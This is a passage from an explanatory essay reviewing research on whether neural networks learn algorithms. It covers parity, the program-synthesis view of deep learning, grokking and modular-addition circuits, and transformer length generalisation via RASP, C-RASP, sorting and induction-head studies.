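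Gradient descent therefore performs near the limit for learners that use averages, and it didn't exceed that limit in these experiments. But the networks learned exact parity rules from gradients alone on the problems they could solve. When researchers trained them repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples, some networks memorised the examples first and learned the rule much later, a pattern called grokking.

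### Why a universality theorem doesn't settle the matter

A theorem by Abbe and Sandon seems to remove the limit. In *On the universality of deep learning*, they proved that neural networks trained by gradient descent can learn in polynomial time anything that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time, including parities. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem holds even with some noise in the gradients.

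This is consistent with the lower bound because training can use one example at a time. With precise enough arithmetic, an update depends on that example alone. The weights can store the example, and later updates can combine it with others, as Gaussian elimination does.

To make this happen, though, somebody has to design the network and its starting weights so that the updates carry out the steps of a chosen learning algorithm. The network learns parities because a person has in effect built a parity-learning method into it. Ordinary training starts with random weights in a general-purpose network, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those weights to turn into such a method. The theorem shows that gradient descent isn't limited to averages in principle, but we can't infer from it which algorithms ordinary training will find.

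### Deep learning as a search for programs

Parity is a deliberately hard case, and many researchers think training does much better on the problems people care about. Zach Furman, who works on the mathematics of neural networks, gives one version of this view in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026). He proposes that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical way to search for simple programs that explain the data. A program, in his sense, is built from simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs. If each piece could depend on every input, a lookup table would also count as a program.

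His model is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff formulated in the 1960s. It considers every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program 20 bits shorter than another starts with about a million times its weight. It then discards the programs that don't fit the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. On any sequence of data, its total loss is guaranteed to exceed that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on how complex the predictor is.

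Parity would be easy for such a learner. Specifying three positions out of 50 takes about 14 bits, and the rest of the program is short, so the right rule would dominate after relatively few examples. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and even the approximations take exponential time. *LLM-ERM* gives the example of programs just 20 symbols long, written with 10 possible symbols, for which there are 10²⁰ candidates.

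Furman doesn't claim to have originated the comparison. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius had already suggested, with many hedges, that gradient descent might be a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction. Furman's essay collects the evidence and identifies which parts of the idea still need mathematics.

#### What networks can represent

People often explain the success of neural networks with the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, given enough neurons. The network in the proof is close to a lookup table. Furman thinks the theorem explains very little, because for an arbitrary function the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

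Furman cites a 1989 result by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli that applies to any method of approximating smooth functions of *d* inputs to within an error ε. The number of parameters must grow at least as fast as ε^(−*d*/*r*), where *r* measures how smooth the functions are. If *r* is 1 and the error is 0.1, 10 inputs need on the order of 10¹⁰ parameters and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. An image has far more than 20 inputs, yet networks of manageable size classify images well, so the functions these networks learn must have some special structure.

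Furman suggests that the structure is compositional, meaning that the function breaks down into small steps, each using the results of earlier ones. Theorists have proved part of the case for this. If a modest-sized Boolean circuit (a set of simple logic gates wired together) can compute a function, so can a modest-sized neural network. Theorists have also proved that, for some functions built in steps, a shallow network needs exponentially more neurons than a deep one does.

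A zigzag function shows why depth helps. Two neurons of the kind described above can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Repeating the fold ten times gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, which a ten-layer network can compute with 20 neurons. In a network with a single hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so the same function needs 1,023 neurons.

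Applying these theorems to real tasks is conjecture. They show that depth helps with functions that have this structure, but nobody has proved that recognising a cat is such a function. Furman accepts that another kind of structure might be responsible.

Representing a program is also much easier than finding it. Parity is compositional, so a small network can compute the parity of 50 bits by combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. But gradient descent has no efficient way to discover which bits matter when many of them do.

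#### Whether training prefers simple programs

The hypothesis therefore depends on what training finds. Furman points to a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same image network twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. It fitted the training images almost perfectly both times, but did well on new images only when trained with the correct labels. The network had enough capacity to memorise all the training images, yet something led it to a solution that generalised when one was available. Furman's explanation is that training tends to find simple programs, and that no simple program fits random labels.

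Such a preference has a plausible mechanism. If a neuron never becomes active, its other weights can take many values without affecting the output. Networks that leave much of their capacity unused therefore occupy a larger part of the space of possible weights. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, makes this precise and shows that Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, favours these regions. Furman thinks that gradient descent favours them too, because the gradient is close to zero in directions that don't affect the output, so training has difficulty moving the weights out of them.

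The Bayesian part of this rests on solid theory, but there is no general proof that gradient descent behaves the same way, or that using little of the network is the same as being a short program. The random-label experiment is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because any preference for regular patterns over arbitrary ones would explain it, including a preference for simple correlation rules.

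### Objections and open problems

Furman acknowledges that neat, fully worked-out examples of algorithms in networks are very rare and could turn out to be exceptions. He also describes two problems that any formal version of the hypothesis would have to solve.

One problem is to say what a program is inside a network. Programs are discrete, so changing one instruction gives a different program, whereas weights vary continuously. If the weights change gradually from carrying out one program to carrying out another, no particular point marks the switch. The other is to explain how small local steps could find good programs when every known general search takes exponential time.

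A commenter on the essay gave parity as a clear example of the second problem and recalled an experiment in which the correct answer was the parity of several simple image-classification tasks. Training stopped working at about four tasks, but worked with up to 20 when the networks also received the right answer for each task. Furman agreed that gradient descent falls substantially short of the Bayesian ideal and gave pseudorandom functions as a second example. These are short programs used in cryptography, whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random ones. If gradient descent could learn them efficiently, it would break the cryptography that relies on them.

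Training can't always find a short program that fits the data. Training that works from averages can't efficiently learn parities, and no efficient method can learn pseudorandom functions if the cryptography behind them is sound. The hypothesis that machine learning discovers algorithms must therefore be limited to programs that training can reach, perhaps because learning one part makes the next part easier to detect. Nobody has yet specified which programs those are, so it is difficult to test the hypothesis on a task where the answer isn't already known.

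Another commenter asked why Furman talks about simple programs rather than simple functions. A lookup table and an elegant method that give the same outputs generalise equally well, since generalisation depends only on outputs. Furman replied, much as Morrison argues, that networks with the same outputs can still respond differently to further training. This is a good reason to care about the method as well as the outputs, but it also makes the missing definition of a program a bigger problem.

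Other commenters noted that a program's length depends on the programming language, so a preference for simplicity has no definite meaning until we choose a language. The design of a network also matters a lot, and engineers get better results by adding altered copies of the training images. Both facts would be odd if networks had a universal preference of the right kind, and they suggest that people supply some of the useful bias by hand.

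A single Boolean circuit accepts inputs of only one length. Furman described Boolean circuits as a universal model of computation, but universality requires a family of circuits, one for each length, and a rule for generating them. This matters for deciding what counts as an algorithm, because a network could contain a perfect circuit for adding ten-digit numbers and still have no method for adding eleven-digit ones.

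A researcher with a doctorate in program synthesis, the field that builds software to write programs, was less impressed for a different reason. He found much of the hypothesis unsurprising and expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, though not the simplest, with many tangled connections between the parts. This is much weaker than the claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction, and it fits better with heuristics like those in the networks that compare numbers.

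In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that no unified framework yet explains why trained networks perform so well, and that networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee. They expect progress from a "learning mechanics" that would predict how training behaves in typical cases, with less emphasis on worst-case guarantees. This could help explain why parity-like obstacles seem to stop training less often than the theorems might suggest. But the theory they describe deals mainly with coarse statistics of training, so it might predict a network's accuracy very well without identifying the method the network uses. They expect it to work alongside research into the inner workings of individual networks.

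## Small networks trained on modular addition

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a learned method in small networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 7 + 8 gives 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

As with parity, neither input alone helps predict the answer, so a network has to combine the two to beat chance. It can still memorise its training pairs, and these networks do so at first.

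### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights to complete tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The networks were given some entries and had to predict the others. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol with no information about its size or order, so a network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

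The most dramatic example was division, with half of the table as training data. The network fitted its training examples almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this pattern grokking, and some of Barak and colleagues' parity networks also showed it.

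The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25–30% of the table, a 1% cut in the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on training and test examples rose together. The networks never generalised on some operations, including *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, for which even 95% of the table was not enough.

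Grokking on its own is weak evidence that a network has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler statistical models, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on image, language and molecule tasks and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Researchers had to examine a network's internal workings to find out what it had learned.

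### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a transformer with a single layer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113. The method they found turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, it works like this:

1. Give each number an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. The number 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8.
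2. Combine them with the school formulas for the sum of two angles. The cosine of the sum is cos 210° cos 240° − sin 210° sin 240° = 0, and the sine is sin 210° cos 240° + cos 210° sin 240° = 1. These belong to an angle of 90 degrees, which is where 210 + 240 = 450 degrees ends up after a full turn.
3. Score every candidate answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/12), where *k* is the frequency, here 1. The score is highest when *c* matches the angle.
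4. Choose the candidate with the highest score. At 30 degrees per hour, 90 degrees is 3.

The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so it leads by only 0.13. A second frequency helps. With *k* = 5, each hour corresponds to 150 degrees, so consecutive numbers land far apart on the circle. Adding the two scores gives the following totals:

| Candidate | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 5 | Total |
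|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 and 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead is now 1. Each frequency has its own near misses, but only the right answer gets the top score from both.

The problem is much worse with 113 numbers on the circle. A single frequency gives the right answer a lead of 0.0015, so tiny errors elsewhere in the network could change the result. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which give a lead of about 2.4 when weighted equally. To get the same lead from one frequency, the network would have to multiply its scores by more than 1,500, which would take much larger weights.

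Networks trained from different random starting weights learn different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network learns. The paper's project page compares the combined waves to a "majority vote", which fairly describes the table above.

### Checking the method

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. That pattern would be surprising in a network that had only memorised pairs, but it doesn't prove that the network adds angles.

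They tested the idea with ablations, which remove or replace part of a network's computation to see how performance changes. When they replaced the values of those 433 neurons with the formula's values, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal had been slightly harmful.

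In another test, they removed the cosine and sine signals for all five frequencies from the neurons' output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula that splits any signal into frequencies. This evidence is stronger than a successful search for a flexible mapping between a network and an algorithm, because the formula can't learn to do modular addition itself.

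The researchers also traced when the method appeared during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples and didn't use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more for its training examples, while its loss on test examples stayed flat. After that, the memorised answers faded and the test loss suddenly dropped. So the network had built the method well before its test accuracy jumped, but the memorised answers were still interfering.

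### The part that regularisation plays

Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drove this change. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so training favours solutions with small weights. Adding angles takes smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions.

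The strength of weight decay also has to be in the right range for a network to grok. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths, with modulus 97. No network grokked at strengths of 0.01 or below. All of them did at strengths from 0.1 to 1, and the average time fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 as the strength increased. Three of the ten grokked at a strength of 2, and none did at 5.

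But weight decay isn't necessary in every case. Power and colleagues used none in the runs meant to show how late generalisation can begin, including the division example. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the delay also persists without it. Weight decay does seem to make the general method much easier to reach on these tasks, and people have to choose its strength. They set up training to favour compact solutions, though they don't tell the network to use angles.

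### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a task doesn't determine the method a network learns, at least at the level of individual steps. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, and some of the networks used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. They called the earlier method the "clock" and the different one the "pizza".

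Both methods place the two numbers on a circle. The clock method then adds their angles, which requires multiplying one number's sines and cosines by the other's. The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 on this clock has its midpoint on that line, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, like finding a slice of pizza.

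This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the method still has difficulty with pairs that are nearly opposite.

The two methods therefore make different mistakes, which Zhong and colleagues checked for. They removed all but one circle from a network they suspected of using the pizza method. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network that used the clock method, accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the numbers, and three circles were enough for 100%.

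The transformer's attention mechanism can multiply signals, which suits the clock method, while its ordinary neurons are better suited to the pizza method. When Zhong and colleagues gradually turned attention down, networks switched from the clock to the pizza at a fairly sharp point. A network's design therefore affects which method it learns, even when the data are identical.

Many networks fitted neither description. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its main number representations matched pure waves almost perfectly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did, and about 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these for later study. The clean examples in the literature may make trained networks seem tidier than they usually are.

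### Two explanations of one network

Researchers can also disagree about networks that are practically identical. In one case, the networks were trained to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing any two in a row has the same result as doing a single one of the 120.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation idea to this task, proposing that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up but argued instead that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the object in position 1 to position 5.

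Suppose a neuron helps detect whether two permutations together move an object from position 1 to position 5. They do if the first moves it to some position and the second moves it from there to position 5.

1. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves the object in position 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
2. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the object it moves to position 5 comes from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
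3. The neuron adds the two numbers. They cancel exactly when the positions match.

If the first permutation moves the object from 1 to 4 and the second moves it from 4 to 5, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. There are 25 such pairs of starting and final positions, and together they identify the permutation.

A single neuron of the usual kind can't do this perfectly, because it outputs zero for negative sums as well as for zero. The network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to detect the negative sums. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would work better if they changed the neurons to output the absolute value of the sum, although it had never trained that way. Across 128 networks, accuracy was perfect after the change and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, and reversing both had no effect, as the explanation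 also predicts.

The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect the improvement. Stander and colleagues found that most of the earlier evidence fitted both explanations, and they couldn't reproduce the rest. They concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Both sides thought the network had learned an algorithm but disagreed about which one, even though they could examine every input and weight.

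A method can also look messier than it is if researchers analyse it in unsuitable terms. Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime seemed to need nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this pattern appeared only because researchers used a Fourier transform designed for addition.

Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, they again found a few clear frequencies. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that the two tasks are the same for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols.

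### A common template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and cosets are versions of a single method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem is a way to split a large problem into small ones. Because 91 is 7 × 13, a number from 0 to 90 is fully determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. To add 45 and 56 modulo 91:

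1. Modulo 7, the numbers are 3 and 0, so the answer has remainder 3. It must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
2. Modulo 13, they are 6 and 4, so the answer has remainder 10. It must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.
3. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

McCracken and colleagues use the same remainders in their example, although their text misprints 13 as 3. Each list is a coset, and the answer is the number that appears in all of them.

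A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use looser lists, which they call approximate cosets, of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. On the 12-hour clock, the numbers closest to 3 are 2 and 4 when *k* is 1, but 8 and 10 when *k* is 5. Only 3 itself is in both lists. Each neuron responds to the numbers in one such list, and the network adds up the responses.

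They also proved that if the neurons follow simple waves with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a good lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. According to their formula, with modulus 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of the top score. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 only doubles the number to eight. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

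*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* tests transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of settings, though some neurons in deeper transformer layers needed more complicated waves. The paper reports that simple sums of waves fit the neurons in the first layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues had used formulas that multiply waves.

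Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the input numbers are an important exception, because they use all of the roughly *n*/2 available frequencies. Adding another layer or trainable representations reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

Whether these networks all learn one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures and still call by the same name. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) goes further and argues that clock and pizza networks use equivalent representations. But the distinction between clock and pizza correctly predicted which sums would fail when a network had only one circle. The template covers both, so it predicts less about such failures.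 It does exclude a lookup table, whose entries would not need to be organised by frequency.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended these findings. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem in networks trained on a related family of tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and periodic features in an image generator that receives the numbers as pictures. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes how each neuron settles on a single frequency during training, although its networks trained on every possible pair, which left no unseen pairs for testing generalization.

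### How far the result reaches

These networks are a clear counterexample to the claim that training can only produce lookup tables and shortcuts. They learned from examples of inputs and outputs alone, without being told that the symbols were numbers or that the numbers formed a circle. Nanda and colleagues' network learned a method that can be written in a few lines of trigonometry, and it correctly answered almost all of the 70% of pairs it hadn't seen. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it as a case study of a network learning an algorithm, and by the definition used here that seems right for numbers from 0 to 112.

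Generalising from this result to other networks is harder. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs and no noise, and the researchers needed existing mathematical theory to recognise the method. A language model deals with far more inputs, and often no exact rule connects them to the right output. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Researchers have since found trigonometric features in language models, but these are only part of how such models do arithmetic.

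Even small networks can revert to shortcuts when the task changes slightly. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds shortest paths between points on a map of connections. Its design closely matched the textbook Bellman–Ford method, and regularisation pushed it towards using few weights. They found a circuit of ten weights that carried out the method. When they trained a network to determine which points can be reached at all, at the same time as finding shortest paths, it inferred reachability from the path lengths it had already computed instead of learning the textbook method for that task.

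He and colleagues trained on maps of up to six points and tested on maps of up to 200, though they checked only points within two steps of the start. A network trained on addition modulo 113 can't be tested on larger numbers even in this limited way, because it has symbols only for its 113 numbers. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can switch immediately to a clock with 114 hours, but this network would need new symbols and more training.

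## Tests on inputs longer than those seen in training

Researchers can't test a network on numbers it has no symbols for, but they can give it a longer list to add up. Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, trained networks to add a list of numbers and give the last digit of the total, which is addition modulo 10. The training lists had lengths of up to 25. Two of the networks did about equally well at that length and very differently beyond it:

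| Length of list | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98% | 100% |
| 30 | 51% | 100% |
| 35 | 11% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% |

The LSTM, an older kind of network, reads a list one item at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, using the same weights at every step. Keeping a running total is a natural method for it and works for lists of any length. The transformer processes the whole list at once. What it learned stopped working on lists slightly longer than those in training, and by length 35 it was practically guessing.

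Ordinary tests on new lists of length 25 would have shown little difference between these networks. Longer lists keep the task the same, and researchers can generate any number of them with known correct answers. Length generalisation means producing correct output on inputs longer than any in training. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) describe it in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* as a sign that a transformer has learned an underlying algorithm rather than rules tied to particular lengths.

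A model can also fail on longer inputs because it was never trained on the later positions. Many transformers learn a separate signal for each position in the input, and if training never uses position 60, its signal stays random. Careful researchers therefore place short examples at different points in a longer window, so that every position gets some training, or leave out the position signals.

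### A programming language for transformers

Transformers do pass some length tests, and researchers have tried to explain which ones by working out what methods suit a transformer's design. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. One kind applies the same calculation separately at each position, as neurons do. Another selects the positions that meet some condition and combines their values, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

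*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) restricted the language further and called the result RASP-L. RASP-L programs can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Position signals that supported such arithmetic for 20 positions might not support it for 50.

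One of their tasks is counting. Given a start marker, the numbers 2 and 5 and the symbol ">", the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker, one item at a time. In words, the program for choosing the next item is:

1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, *a* and *b*.
2. Look at the latest item. If it is ">", write *a*. If it is *b*, write the end marker.
3. Otherwise, write the number that follows the latest item.

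No step in counting from *a* to *b* depends on how far apart they are. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers could count almost perfectly through sequences of 100. But each number from 0 to 155 was a separate symbol, so the transformers had to learn what follows each one, in effect as a lookup table, and could not count through numbers they hadn't learned.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

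- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs.

They suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This resembles Furman's hypothesis about training as a search for programs. It also answers the objection that a program's length depends on the programming language, because it specifies RASP-L, a language based on the network's design.

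The conjecture fitted the results on all seven tasks in the main experiments. Transformers generalised on the four tasks for which the researchers could write a simple program: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol in a string, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. On the most-frequent-symbol task, which had 52 possible symbols, even networks trained on strings of up to 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% at length 60. Transformers failed to generalise on the other three tasks: addition, parity, and copying a string of only two symbols. For addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training.

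People see almost no difference between copying a string with repeated symbols and copying one without. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original string for the symbol it just wrote and copy the one after it. If symbols repeat, that search finds several matches, so the network has to keep track of its exact position instead.

Zhou and colleagues claim only to predict which tasks will generalize to longer inputs; they don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program. Their test also depends on people's skill at writing RASP-L, since failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large transformers with random starting weights would probably mix many computations chaotically, so even a task with a short program might be hard to learn.

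### What theorists have proved

C-RASP is a more precisely defined relative of RASP-L. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare the counts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking brackets that nest at most four deep. At every position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones must be between 0 and 4, and at the end it must be 0. The string "(()" fails because the difference ends at 1, and "())(" fails at the third position, where the difference is −1.

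Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner sees the right output for every input up to half of some maximum length. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one with close to the lowest penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers, the size of the weights, the precision of the arithmetic and the strength of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program can do the task and the maximum length is large enough, the chosen transformer gives the right output for every input up to that length. The proof works because limiting the penalty leaves only a finite number of underlying algorithms, and long enough inputs rule out the wrong ones.

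Real training uses a sample of inputs and doesn't minimise this penalty, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular network, but it has been a good guide to experiments. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers tend to generalise on tasks that C-RASP can express and to fail on tasks that it can't.

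The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate this length for C-RASP programs in general, even with a known limit on the program's size. They showed that a C-RASP program can check whether the counts of different letters in a string solve a given equation in whole numbers. Such a program accepts some string only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can determine that for every equation. If the shortest string it accepts is very long, the program gives the same answers on all shorter strings as a program that accepts nothing. Three-digit training data similarly failed to distinguish two methods of comparing numbers, but a single pair such as 99 and 100 was enough to separate them.

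The result is better for transformers with fixed-precision arithmetic, as on real computers. Yang and colleagues proved that training lengths exponential in the size of the program are then enough for length generalization, and in the worst case necessary. Henry and colleagues found that lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more examples, because some differences between methods rarely appear in short strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its researchers know of, but lists the lack of a computable bound among the framework's problems.

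### Two ways to sort

Even when a short program can do a task, training may not find a method that generalises. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. They compared networks that all appeared to sort such lists perfectly and had the same training data but different random starting weights. When they removed the second layer's attention, some networks sorted as well as before, and the rest got almost every list wrong.

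The networks that didn't need the second layer's attention use what Gatmiry and colleagues call a single-stage method. The first layer's attention spreads over several candidates for the next number in order, and later parts of the network choose among them. In the two-stage method, the first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit, and the second layer's attention searches between the current number and that limit. Only the two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

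The difference comes mainly from numbers that are close together. If the numbers range from 1 to 128, neighbours in a sorted list of 16 are about 7.6 apart on average, while a list of 128 contains every number, so all the gaps are 1. Longer lists therefore contain many more small gaps, which single-stage networks handle badly. These networks fail even on lists of the training length if the numbers are consecutive, such as 41 to 56 in a scrambled order. Only about one random list of 16 in a billion billion is consecutive, and training used only about 246 million lists, so an ordinary test would almost certainly not reveal the fault.

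If an algorithm must be right on every input in its range, the single-stage method isn't an algorithm for sorting 16 numbers, despite the paper's title. The tests on longer lists exposed this existing weakness.

Very small changes to the starting weights determined which method a network learned. When the starting weights in both layers had a typical size of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks learned the two-stage method. Raising the typical size to 0.013 in only the second layer increased that number to 100, while raising it to 0.012 in only the first layer reduced it to zero.

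The sorting results complicate Zhou and colleagues' conjecture but don't refute it. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, but training on lists of a single length doesn't meet the conjecture's condition about varied data. In Zhou and colleagues' counting task, networks trained on a single length didn't generalise at all, but some of the sorting networks did, so varied lengths aren't always necessary.

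The pattern reversed for finding the smallest number in a list, where single-stage networks generalised better than the more elaborate two-stage ones. This was because the two-stage networks had trouble when many values were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. Whether a method keeps working on longer inputs depends on whether the inputs it gets wrong become more common as length increases, not on how simple or complex it is.

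### How varied data select a method

Training data can also determine which of two methods a network learns, even if both give the right answer on every training example. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task in which a trigger symbol appears twice and the network must repeat whatever followed it the first time. For the input B, D, F, X, 7, H, J, L, X, where X is the trigger, the answer is 7.

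Suppose a network reads B D F X Q H J L X and must predict Q, the symbol that followed the first X. An induction head, a kind of attention head common in language models, does this by finding the earlier X and copying the next symbol. But a network could also succeed on the training data by copying the middle symbol, because the stretch before the first X (here B D F) was always as long as the stretch between the answer and the second X (here H J L). If the stretches have different lengths, only the induction head still works.

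Kawata and colleagues proved that training produces an induction head when the examples are spread widely enough over different lengths, and the positional shortcut when they are too concentrated. They measure concentration by dividing the largest value of *q*ₗ/*l* by the sum of all such values, where *q*ₗ is the share of examples whose stretches have length *l*. The result is 1 if every stretch has length 10, and about 0.14 if lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. The cut-off between the two outcomes is roughly inversely proportional to the number of different triggers.

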